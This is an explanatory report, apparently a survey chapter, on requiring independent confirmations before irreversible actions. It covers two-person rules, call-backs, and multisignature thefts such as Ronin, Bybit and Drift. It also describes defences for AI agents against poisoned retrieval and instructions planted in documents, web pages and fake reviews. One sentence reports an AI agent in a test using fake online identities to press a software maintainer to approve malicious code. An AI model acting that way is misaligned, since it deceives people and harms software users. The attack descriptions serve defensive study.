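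Looking for a single source behind every list is not enough to find m. Suppose three lists draw on databases P, Q and R. The first list includes a name only if P and Q both contain it, the second only if Q and R do, and the third only if P and R do. Deleting a name from any one database still leaves it on one list, but deleting it from any two removes it from all three lists, so m = 2.

Suppose five directories give a supplier's bank account number, and two of them copy a third. An attacker who corrupts the third directory can forge three of the five entries, which is enough to win a majority vote. If all five directories were independent, the vote could withstand two corrupt ones. Pandey and colleagues therefore use b, the largest number of attestations that corrupt domains can change, instead of the number of corrupt domains. The system needs more than 2b attestations to be certain of the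 true value. In this example, b is 3 for an attacker who can corrupt one domain, so the system needs at least seven attestations.

Finding a minimum hitting set can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many overlapping domains. The sets that arise in practice are usually small, and the researchers' software finds the exact minimum for most of them. A faster approximate method may find a hitting set larger than necessary. If it finds four domains when three would be enough, the designer will think the system is safer than it is.

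### One vote for each control domain

An attacker who controls a single source can make it look like several. They might post an altered invoice in three places, or use one supplier account to issue an invoice, a letter and a statement that all show the same false bank account.

Tracing each document to its original and allowing one vote per original stops the first trick, because the three copies of the invoice then count as one vote. But the letter and the statement are also originals, so with the invoice they would still count as three votes. Pandey and colleagues instead allow one vote per control domain, which stops both tricks.

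Extra votes can also help an attacker block a correct payment. Suppose the attacker controls one of three sources. The two honest sources each issue one record with the right account, and the attacker issues two with the wrong one. If every original record has a vote, the result is a tie and the system abstains, whereas with one vote per domain the right account wins by two to one. The researchers' software behaved this way when they simulated the attack.

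Counting confirmations by domain fails without authentication. When the researchers removed authentication from their software, an attacker could invent new sources, give each a vote and succeed every time.

### How often separate sources exist

Pandey and colleagues studied OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists from many authorities, to find out how much corroboration real records offer. The database contained 70,966 sanctioned entities. The researchers first treated every dataset as a separate source, then merged datasets from the same jurisdiction or organisation.

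| Issuing domains for each entity | Every dataset separate | Related datasets merged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

After merging, about three-quarters of the entities depended on a single issuing domain, and only about 15% had three or more. Merging removed about a third of the entities that had seemed to have at least three sources.

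Even these figures are proxies that probably overstate the true counts. Two governments may rely on the same upstream data or coordinate their decisions, and merging their datasets does not reveal that. To find the true counts, researchers would have to compare the programme, type of measure and legal basis behind each entry. An entry with a low count may still be correct, because one government may sanction a company that no other government has reason to list.

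The researchers also examined 450 packages from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. They looked for three kinds of evidence about where a package's source code came from: the registry's listing of the repository where the developers keep the code, a signed record of which repository a build service used to make the package, and a mention of the package in the repository itself.

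About 16% of the packages appeared to have all three sources. But GitHub, a code-hosting service, had produced every signed build record and hosted the repositories that named the packages. An attacker who took over one repository could forge both pieces of evidence, so they counted as a single domain. None of the 450 packages had three independent sources, and about 90% of the well-documented ones had exactly two. Of a further 300 packages from PyPI, a registry for the Python language, about 32% appeared to have three sources, but none did after accounting for GitHub's role. These counts are also upper-bound proxies.

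Comparing two sources can still reveal false information from one of them. The researchers simulated an attack in which the npm registry named a malicious repository. Their software detected the disagreement for every package with a second source and approved none of the false repositories, while a system that trusted the registry alone accepted them all. With two sources, though, the software could only abstain when they disagreed.

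The age and popularity of a repository offer another clue. The 307 repositories that the packages named had a median age of 11 years and a median of 260 stars, which users give to repositories that interest them. Someone who has just set up an imitation of a well-known repository cannot easily fake such a history. But a long history shows only that the repository is well established, not that a particular package came from it, so Pandey and colleagues do not count it as a third source.

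All these counts depend on knowing where each record came from. Pandey and colleagues recommend assigning all records of unknown origin to a single "unknown" domain. This may make the system abstain when it could safely have acted, but an attacker who hides the origin of ten false records gains only one vote.

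## People as confirmers: two-person rules, call-backs and shared keys

Where no second independent record exists, a person may still be able to check the facts independently. Many organisations therefore require one or more people to agree before the system does anything irreversible. People can recognise that a request makes no sense, which a rule that only counts confirmations cannot. But they also trust colleagues and defer to seniors, and an attacker can exploit both habits.

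### How a two-person rule works

Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must both take part in an action. In an American missile control centre, for example, two officers receive a launch order and each compares its code with one from a locked safe. If both accept the order, they turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

The two-person rule for nuclear launch is a 2-of-2 rule in which the channels are people. It can stop one disloyal or disturbed officer, but not a genuine order based on a false warning, because both officers check only where the order came from. The American president alone decides whether to give that order. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over nuclear use, but they did not specify how many people must agree or what evidence those people should see.

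Companies use a similar rule for payments, in which one clerk enters the payment and a second releases it. The software has to tell the two clerks apart, since a clerk who knows his colleague's password can do both steps.

Who chooses the second person also matters. Suppose two of a company's 100 clerks are dishonest and know about each other. If clerks can choose who releases their payments, these two will choose each other. If the software picks one of the remaining 99 at random, a dishonest clerk has a 1 in 99 chance of getting his accomplice, and any honest colleague who sees the false payment may report it.

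### Whether a second person catches mistakes

Hospitals have tested two-person rules directly, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The second nurse's check is independent if she reads the prescription and works out the dose before hearing her colleague's answer, and primed if her colleague gives her some of the answer first.

Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 180 milligrams. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and prepares 315 milligrams. A second nurse who calculates the dose from the child's chart will get 180 milligrams and notice the difference. But if the first nurse says "21 kilos, so 315 milligrams", the second may check only the multiplication, which is correct.

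If 5% of doses are wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of the errors, 0.5% of doses will still be wrong after the check. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* gives the same final figure. But if priming causes the checker to miss 90% of the errors (an illustrative figure), 4.5% of doses will still be wrong.

Observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital over 22 weeks in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses checked 36, or 1%, independently. They did primed checks on 92.5%, and incomplete checks or none on the rest. A second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for about a quarter.

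| Errors per 100 doses | With a double check | With an incomplete check or none |
|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 |

The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so many errors were minor. Where the rule required a check, checking made no detectable difference. Where nurses chose to check, it was associated with fewer errors, perhaps because they asked for help when they were unsure. The less experienced nurses asked more often. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so something else about those nurses or doses could explain the result. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether independence helps. Checking took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital, at an estimated cost of 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

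Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double checking in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated only three as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, linked double checks to fewer errors. Another found no statistically significant effect, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded there was too little evidence to say whether a second check reduces errors.

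The study without a significant effect was an experiment with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs who had to double-check, a third noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the other pairs. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones did. However, the numbers were small, and the two groups handled different drugs. The double-checking group gave insulin, and nurses may be more careful with it whether or not they have to double-check.

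Other studies found less benefit from double checks. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could have stopped before the medicine reached the patient. None was stopped, and in 14 cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the mistake. A children's intensive care unit reviewed almost 38,000 high-risk doses over 40 months, during which it changed from double to single checks. Reported errors did not change significantly, although staff do not report every error. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with about two minutes for a single check.

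Nurses have practical reasons for not checking independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also think the check is unnecessary. One nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* said that a dose that was right on Wednesday was "still right today". On the wards in that study, primed checks had become a way to collect the required two signatures.

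The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP accepts that good studies are scarce but disagrees with the reviewers about what to conclude from that. Fewer compulsory checks would at least leave nurses more time to do each one properly. The case for independence rests mainly on reasoning and one small experiment, but the Sydney figures are strong evidence that requiring checks to be independent may not make them so.

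None of these nurses faced somebody who wanted the error to get through. A fraudster can deliberately prime the second person, for instance by sending a false invoice with a false explanation of why it is correct.

### Calling back on a number already on file

A call-back confirms a request over a second route that the requester did not choose. If a supplier emails a company to say that its bank account has changed, the clerk looks up the telephone number that the company recorded when it first hired the supplier, rings it and asks for someone she knows is responsible for payments. She does not reply to the email or use any number in it, because a forger would have supplied his own.

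She then asks that person for the new account number rather than reading out the one in the email and asking whether it is right, because a busy person might simply agree. She changes the record only if the two numbers match. If nobody answers, the old account stays in place.

The number on file is a trusted anchor, meaning a record fixed beforehand that the attacker is assumed to be unable to change. But an attacker might write in March to change the supplier's telephone number and again in April to change its bank account, so that the clerk's call to confirm the new account reaches the attacker. The company therefore has to confirm a new telephone number by ringing the old one. A call-back also gives no protection if the attacker has an accomplice in the supplier's accounts office or can divert the supplier's calls.

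### A video call with false colleagues

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in London, requesting a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the officer and other staff, according to Fortune (2024). The people on the screen were deepfakes, artificial video and sound that imitate real people.

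The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Police received a report on January 29, after the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

Several colleagues seemed to confirm the original message. But the fraudsters controlled the message and everyone else on the call, so all the confirmations came from one control domain.

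The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with the company. If he had made the same check before the first transfer, using a number already on file, he would probably have prevented the loss. The demand for secrecy discouraged him from checking. A company can reduce this pressure with a rule that secrecy never exempts a payment from a call-back, even when the chief financial officer requests the payment.

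Software projects face similar attempts because a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, may know contributors only by their online names. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent being tested had used fake online identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Splitting a key among several people

Cryptography can enforce agreement without anyone having to recognise a face or a voice. The simplest approach is to split one secret key with Shamir's method, which relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on.

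Suppose the secret is 5, and the owner wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. He picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The arithmetic wraps round at 11, so that 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. The three people receive these points:

x = 1, y = 8

x = 2, y = 0

x = 3, y = 3

Any two of them can work out the line and read off its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The first and second, for example, see y go from 8 to 0, which is a rise of 3 because the numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. The height at x = 0 is therefore 8 − 3 = 5. The first person alone learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the 11 possible secrets exactly one slope gives y = 8 at x = 1. Real systems use very large numbers in place of 11, and a curve with more bends if k is larger than two.

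But once the holders combine their pieces, the whole key exists on one computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. A multi-signature scheme avoids this by giving each holder their own complete key. Each holder signs the same transaction separately, and a program carries it out only after counting valid signatures from k different keys. In a related method, threshold signing, the holders use their pieces to produce one joint signature without assembling the key.

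Multi-signature schemes are common in cryptocurrency, where payments usually can't be reversed. Thieves have still stolen large sums from systems that use them, generally without breaking the cryptography.

### Five signatures from one company's systems

The games company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Users could move money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain through a "bridge", which held their deposits. Nine computers called validators monitored deposits and withdrawals, and Ronin's *Community Alert* explained that the bridge paid out when five of them had signed. An attacker should therefore have needed to corrupt five separate key holders.

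Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how the company's systems came to provide a fifth signature. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling to handle a very large number of users, and the Axie DAO, which ran another validator, allowed it to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

Attackers later deceived a Sky Mavis employee and used his access to break into the company's network. This let them sign with the company's four keys and obtain the fifth signature through the old permission. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The US government blamed North Korean hackers.

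Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could supply all five signatures that the 5-of-9 rule required. Without the forgotten permission, they would still have needed only one more signature. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it learned of the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw his money.

Sky Mavis increased the number of validators to 11 and planned to have 21 within three months. More validators help only if separate organisations run them and the number of required signatures rises too. If five signatures were still enough, an attacker would have more keys to choose from. The company also decided to require a person to approve very large withdrawals, which adds a different kind of confirmation.

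In April 2026, attackers stole about $290 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project that used a service called LayerZero to carry messages between blockchains. A verifier had to confirm each message before the receiving side released any tokens, and Kelp relied on only one verifier, which LayerZero ran. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), the attackers corrupted servers that supplied this verifier with data. The verifier then approved a false message.

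LayerZero blamed Kelp for choosing a single verifier, while Kelp blamed LayerZero's default settings, according to crypto.news' *Kelp DAO blames LayerZero defaults for $290m rsETH bridge disaster* (2026). LayerZero correctly argued that there was no independent verifier to reject the forgery, but a second verifier that took its data from the same servers might have approved it too.

### Signers who saw a false transaction

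On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The wallet used a multi-signature scheme, but the thieves did not need to steal the signers' keys. The signers approved transactions through a web page from another company, Safe{Wallet}.

According to an interim investigation reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the attackers first took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit. The altered page showed the signers a legitimate transaction but sent a different one for them to sign. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the substituted transaction changed the program that controlled the wallet, which let the attackers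 empty it.

The signers were different people with different keys, and every signature was genuine. But they all learned what they were signing from the same page, so they were no more independent than the command posts that received NORAD's false missile warning in 1979. In effect, each signer checked against an answer that the attackers had supplied.

A signer can avoid this by copying the raw transaction to a separate device, decoding it with software from another supplier, and comparing the result with the payment he meant to approve. One careful signer may not be enough, because blocking a transaction under a 3-of-5 rule takes three refusals. An attacker can still collect the three signatures he needs from the other four signers, unless the careful signer warns them in time.

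Approvals can also become dangerous with age. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, gave five people on its "Security Council" the keys to its administrative powers. Attackers persuaded two of them to sign malicious transactions in advance, probably by disguising what the transactions would do, according to BlockSec (2026), a security firm. On April 1, 2026, the attackers used those two signatures, which were all they needed, to take over the council's powers and steal about $285 million.

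A Solana transaction normally expires soon after someone signs it. The attackers used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it. This let them collect the signatures one at a time and choose when to use them. According to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026), the council approved the transactions weeks before they took effect, so the signers had no reason to connect a routine-looking request with the later theft.

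Under Drift's rule, an attacker needed two signers to forge an action but would have had to silence four to block one. That suits an emergency council whose members may be asleep or travelling, but it protects poorly against deception. If approvals had expired quickly, the attackers would have had to deceive both signers at almost the same time. A compulsory delay before any change took effect would have given the other three members a chance to object.

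Accounts differ on how much the attack on Drift depended on deceiving people. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that Drift called it a novel attack involving durable nonces, while Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) blames North Korean agents who exploited human trust. Both explanations can be true, since the durable nonces would have been useless without signatures from people who misunderstood what they were approving.

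### Access to AI model weights

AI companies use two-person rules to protect their own models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic introduced stricter security measures, called ASL-3, in May 2025, which included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack an AI company, including bribing and extorting its staff. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. A two-person rule complements these measures because a thief who bribes one employee still needs another to agree. But the second employee must see and understand the actual command, because both employees could be deceived if the display labelled a copy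 of the weights as a routine backup.

Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (both illustrative figures), copying them out would take more than 11 days. That would give other staff time to notice the transfer, even if the attacker had deceived both people who approved it.

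## AI agents that compare several sources before acting

An altered document can change how an AI agent treats its other sources, much as a fraudster can prime a second signer with a false explanation. Suppose a company's agent reads a purchase order, a contract and an invoice before it pays a supplier. The simplest design joins all three into one text and asks the model whom to pay. If someone has added a false statement to the invoice that the other two documents are out of date, the model reads it alongside them and may ignore them.

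The software limits this influence by isolating each document in its own model call, so nothing in the invoice can affect how the model reads the contract. Each call returns only a few values, such as a name or an account number, and a fixed procedure combines them. A malicious line in the invoice can still make the model extract a false value, but it doesn't give the attacker control over the whole decision.

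### Reading passages one at a time

The approach comes from question answering. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) hid an instruction in one of ten passages and asked questions from a news quiz. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, and Mistral-7B did so 66% of the time.

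The RobustRAG defence asks the model the question once for each passage and discards any reply of "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, it then takes a majority vote. Suppose nine benign passages produce six votes for one answer and three for another. A single malicious passage can add only one vote, so it can't change the winner. In general, an answer is safe if its lead among the benign passages is larger than the number of malicious ones.

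Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this. One collects the keywords from each reply, counts each keyword at most once per reply and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. With the settings used for short answers, a keyword survives if the number of replies containing it is at least:

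threshold = the smaller of 0.2n and 3

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten did, the threshold is two, so one malicious passage can't introduce a keyword by itself. But if only five did, the threshold falls to one and the attacker's keyword is kept. The protection is weakest when few sources contain relevant information.

The other method works while the model is writing. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. RobustRAG adds up these probabilities across the passages. If the model gives "Everest" a probability of 0.8 with each of nine genuine passages, the total for "Everest" is 7.2, while a malicious passage can add at most 1 to the total for "Fuji". When generating longer texts, if the highest total is only slightly above the second highest, RobustRAG uses the token the model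 would have chosen without any passages.

Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions for which the answer provably stays correct whatever one malicious passage contains. It was about 70% for multiple-choice questions and between 26% and 38% for short answers. The attacks they tried did less damage than this worst case, and the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. The tests used only 100 questions from each set, or 50 for biographies.

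The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. Without an attack, accuracy on short answers usually changed little, but quality fell when the model had to write a biography. Llama's biography score dropped from 71.8 out of 100 to between 62.2 and 70.6, depending on the method. Isolating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that combine facts from two passages, because no single model call includes both. The guarantee disappears once there are as many malicious passages as useful ones, and certified accuracy was zero when five out of ten passages were malicious.

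Later designs try to reduce these drawbacks. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticises RobustRAG's performance when there is no attack and gives more weight to passages that rank higher in the search results or have better reliability scores. This helps if the ranking is sound, but Xiang and colleagues had deliberately ignored rank because an attacker can manipulate it. *PRA-RAG* (2026) objects to the amount of computation RobustRAG needs and proposes another way of combining passages with a provable guarantee. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also proposes a method with such a guarantee.

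*RAGSentinel* also describes AstuteRAG, a 2025 method that prompts the model for relevant information from its training and compares this with the retrieved passages. A web page forged after training can't change that information, so the method adds a separate channel. The information from training may be out of date, though, which is one of the reasons for searching.

### Paying one invoice

A payment has several parts that must all be right, and the evidence for each is different. Pandey and colleagues designed a program, which they call a certifier, that checks each part of an agent's proposed payment before any money moves.

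Suppose a manager tells the agent to pay Harrow Tools for order 731, up to £5,000. Before the agent reads any outside document, the software records the type of action, the order number, the spending limit, the permitted destinations and the required documents. Outside text can fill in only the values this record leaves open. If a forged invoice is for order 732 instead, the software rejects it, even if every detail about order 732 is correct. Without this record, several sources might agree on the details of the wrong transaction.

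The model then reads each document in a separate call. Ordinary code puts the extracted values into a standard form, so "£4,800.00" and "4800" count as the same amount. The certifier applies a different rule to each part of the payment.

The certifier can check the payee by comparing the several documents that name the supplier. Under its stricter rule, all the required sources must agree. Under its voting rule, it accepts a name if the number of sources that disagree is no more than the attacker could have corrupted, and no other name passes the same test. For example, with five independent sources and at most one corrupt, four sources must agree on a name.

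**Amount.** The purchase order gives the price the company authorised, and the invoice gives the sum the supplier is charging. These are different facts, so a vote between them would make little sense. The certifier instead checks that the invoiced sum is no more than the authorised price plus a small tolerance. This limits the loss but doesn't prove that the sum is right. If Harrow Tools is owed £4,800 and the limit is £5,000, a false invoice for £4,990 would pass.

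Often only the invoice gives the account number, and the invoice can't confirm its own number, so the certifier relies on trusted anchors, like the telephone number on file in a call-back. It accepts the account only if the account is on a list the company made when it first took on the supplier and the bank confirms that the account is in the payee's name.

If any part fails, the certifier withholds the payment and refers it to a person.

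To test whether each safeguard was necessary, the researchers removed them one at a time in tests without a language model, in which the attacker controlled one source. Without the number that ties every document to one transaction, the attacker could attach an amount from another transaction. Without the list of approved accounts, he could open an account in the supplier's name and pass the bank's check. Each attack succeeded every time without the relevant safeguard and never with it. The experiment shows that these safeguards are needed, but it covered only attacks that the researchers had thought to include.

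### Acting only when one payment fits

The certifier relies on the theorem that a system which must never act wrongly may act only when exactly one answer fits the reports, a condition called singleton feasibility. Here an answer is a whole payment. A payment is feasible if k corrupt control domains could explain every document that contradicts it, where k is the largest number of domains the designer thinks an attacker could corrupt.

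The correct payment is always feasible, because the attacker's corruption explains every document that contradicts it. If only one payment is feasible, it must therefore be the correct one. Pandey and colleagues also prove that any system with the same guarantee must abstain whenever this one does.

The limit of k corrupt sources applies to the whole payment, so evidence about one part can settle another. Suppose at most one source is corrupt. The purchase order names Harrow Tools as the payee, while the invoice names Harlow Tools. Either could be false. But the order and the contract both give the currency as pounds, and the invoice gives it as dollars. If the invoice were right, the order and the contract would both be corrupt, which would exceed the limit. The invoice must be the corrupt source, so the payee is Harrow Tools.

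The working certifier decides each part separately instead of using this reasoning, so it would abstain over the payee's name. This is still safe, but the software sometimes withholds payments that the theorem would allow.

The theorem also explains why the account needs an anchor. If the account comes from a single source that might be corrupt, at least two accounts are always feasible, and an agent cannot tell which is correct by reading carefully.

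### Trials on five models

Pandey and colleagues tested the certifier with five commercial models. Each model handled 80 payments, with five documents as evidence for each payment. In 54 cases, one document contained an instruction meant to change the payee, the account or the amount. They compared the certifier with a naive agent that gave the model all five documents together and made whatever payment the model proposed.

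| Model | Followed the instruction when reading the tampered document alone | Unsafe payments by the naive agent | Unsafe payments with the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Reading documents together can help a model notice a false value. GPT-5.5 accepted the false value every time it saw the tampered document alone, but sometimes rejected it when the other four documents contradicted it. Reading each document separately removes this chance to compare them, but it also prevents a mistake about one document from spreading to the others, so four correct values remain to outvote the false one.

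The certifier rarely withheld a payment it should have made. With five sources, it withheld at worst one of 26 untampered payments, with Claude Opus 4.8. With three sources and the stricter rule that all must agree, it withheld up to 12% of untampered payments, and one tampered document was enough to stop a payment.

Even with no unsafe payments in 54 attacks, the true rate for each model could be about 5%. The attacker also didn't adapt his text to the model. A separate test of 2,000 simulated cases involved no language model, but the attacker knew how the certifier worked and could revise the one source he controlled after each refusal. He never obtained a false payment, but he could block the correct one with five of the six kinds of false record. When he used the sixth, substituting another supplier's name, the certifier outvoted him and paid correctly.

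### One model reads every source

The most important limit is that the same model usually reads all the documents, so it is a shared point of failure, like software that merges satellite and radar data. A dishonest model provider could return the same false payee in every call, and all the votes would then agree on it.

Misreadings of honest documents are dangerous only if several produce the same wrong value, because the other values will contradict a single error. An attacker who controls one of five sources would need misreadings of three honest documents to match his false value. Pandey and colleagues looked for early signs of this in 150 cases, using each of the five models alone and then a different model for each document. In 654 readings of untampered documents per arrangement, no reading produced the attacker's value and no two agreed on any wrong value. They put the rate of such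 coincidences below 2% for each arrangement. These results are reassuring about ordinary errors on these documents, but the test did not include a dishonest provider or a fault that affects every reading.

The test did expose a smaller problem with one supplier's name, which contained Cyrillic letters that some models converted to Latin ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 converted them in some readings but not in others, so the certifier treated the results as two different names and abstained in 4% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 converted the letters consistently, which kept its readings in agreement, so the certifier never abstained for this reason.

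### When many searches lead to the same few pages

A company usually knows who sent it a contract, but an agent that searches the open web often can't tell who wrote a page or whether one page copied another. Searching more widely doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, because the extra results may not come from separate sources.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source systems. One system, STORM, retrieved about 28 different pages per question. But 17% to 23% of the pages the systems found were on sites where anyone can post, mostly Reddit, and the same pages kept recurring across questions. For each system, at least ten of the 11 topics had at least one such recurring page. One system retrieved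 the same YouTube video for 11 questions about a product comparison.

An attacker can find these pages by running similar searches, then add a comment to one of them. The researchers simulated this by altering search results before they reached the agent, so nothing false appeared on the live web. They added about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business.

| System | Runs in which the altered page was retrieved | Of those, reports that mentioned the invented name | All reports that mentioned it |
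|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In one example, a report on restaurants near Austin, Texas, recommended a Mexican restaurant that didn't exist. When the systems read whole Reddit threads instead of short search extracts, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they read. The invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which the systems had retrieved an altered page.

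These systems could repeat a recommendation that appeared on only one page, which amounts to a 1-of-n rule. Searching more widely gave them more chances to find a page the attacker had altered. When the researchers altered three pages instead of one, all three systems mentioned the invented name more often.

The three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and a newer one might be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without publishing false claims, but they could count those systems' citations. About 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to pages that anyone could edit or add to, compared with 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

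Filters helped little. Some look for unnatural writing, but the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts around it, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine posts instead. Blocking eight large sites stops attacks on those sites but also removes genuine advice. Average scores for report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that the scores measure what readers lose.

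### Tracing evidence to its root

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-step rubric to score answers by how far they get. The first three steps require an answer to cite a relevant document, support its main claim with at least two sources, and show that those sources trace back to at least two independent origins. The other three concern whether the answer notices disagreement, describes it fairly and weighs the sources sensibly.

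The researchers applied the rubric to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed an automatic check for correctness. About a third cited several web addresses that led back to one root. A reader who counted the links would have thought these answers better supported than they were.

The researchers also used the rubric in training. They taught a small model to apply it and rewarded a search agent for higher scores. The agent's average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores measure how well the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

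Counting roots detects copies, but detecting several original pages by one attacker requires counting control domains. Shared ownership of pages may be unknown on the open web, so a judge of this kind has to infer independence from the text and the address.

### Telling an agent to seek corroboration

Developers can also instruct an agent not to accept a claim until independent sources support it. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this against false safety warnings. In one example, the attacker posts reviews claiming that a tour operator abandoned a family during a medical emergency, and recommends a rival he owns. The reviews contain no instruction to the agent, but it rejects the honest operator out of caution and chooses the attacker's business.

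On a page of 120 reviews, four false ones were almost as effective as 32, misleading the agents 74% of the time compared with 78%. The agents were therefore not weighing the number of warnings against the number of good reviews.

The researchers then gave three models a short instruction to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were similar in wording, timing or structure. The models could mention such a claim but not reject a business because of it without independent support. Across 450 answers, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the false hazard in 98% of answers but rejected an honest business because of it in only 4%, down from 91%.

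This is a large effect for a few lines of text, but the attacker hadn't seen the instruction. Zendel and colleagues warn that an attacker who had seen it could fake corroboration by spreading the claim over more accounts and sites and varying the wording. They also point out that a genuine warning from a single customer would have to wait for support, and they did not measure how often that would put someone at risk. They tested the instruction only against false warnings, and it doesn't cover false praise, which also steered most of the models they studied.

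Results from another experiment suggest that the warning about manufactured corroboration is justified. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, added pages about invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages and asked ten agents for shopping advice. They kept the number of false pages the same but made them more convincing in three stages. The claim first appeared on its own, then inside guides and reviews, and finally alongside ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm one another.

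| False evidence | Cautioned agents that found and read independent evidence | Cautioned agents that endorsed the invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| Claim inside guides and reviews | 17.1% | 36.3% |
| Claim with apparent corroboration | 17.2% | 38.6% |

All the agents in the table had a prompt telling them to be cautious, and the figures cover only cases in which they had seen the invented brand. They checked independent evidence equally often at every stage, but endorsed the brand more often as the false evidence came to seem better supported. Without the prompt, agents checked in only about 2% of cases.

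Results varied widely between models. Faced with apparent corroboration, Kimi K3 endorsed the invented brand 19% of the time and GLM-4.7-Flash 47%, and some models did no worse at the last stage than at the first. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped, cutting Qwen3.8-27B's endorsements from 43% to 24% with the cautious prompt. Bi and colleagues used a different prompt and attack from those in the test with safety warnings, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the 95% reduction would remain if an attacker adapted.

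### Stopping outside text from giving commands

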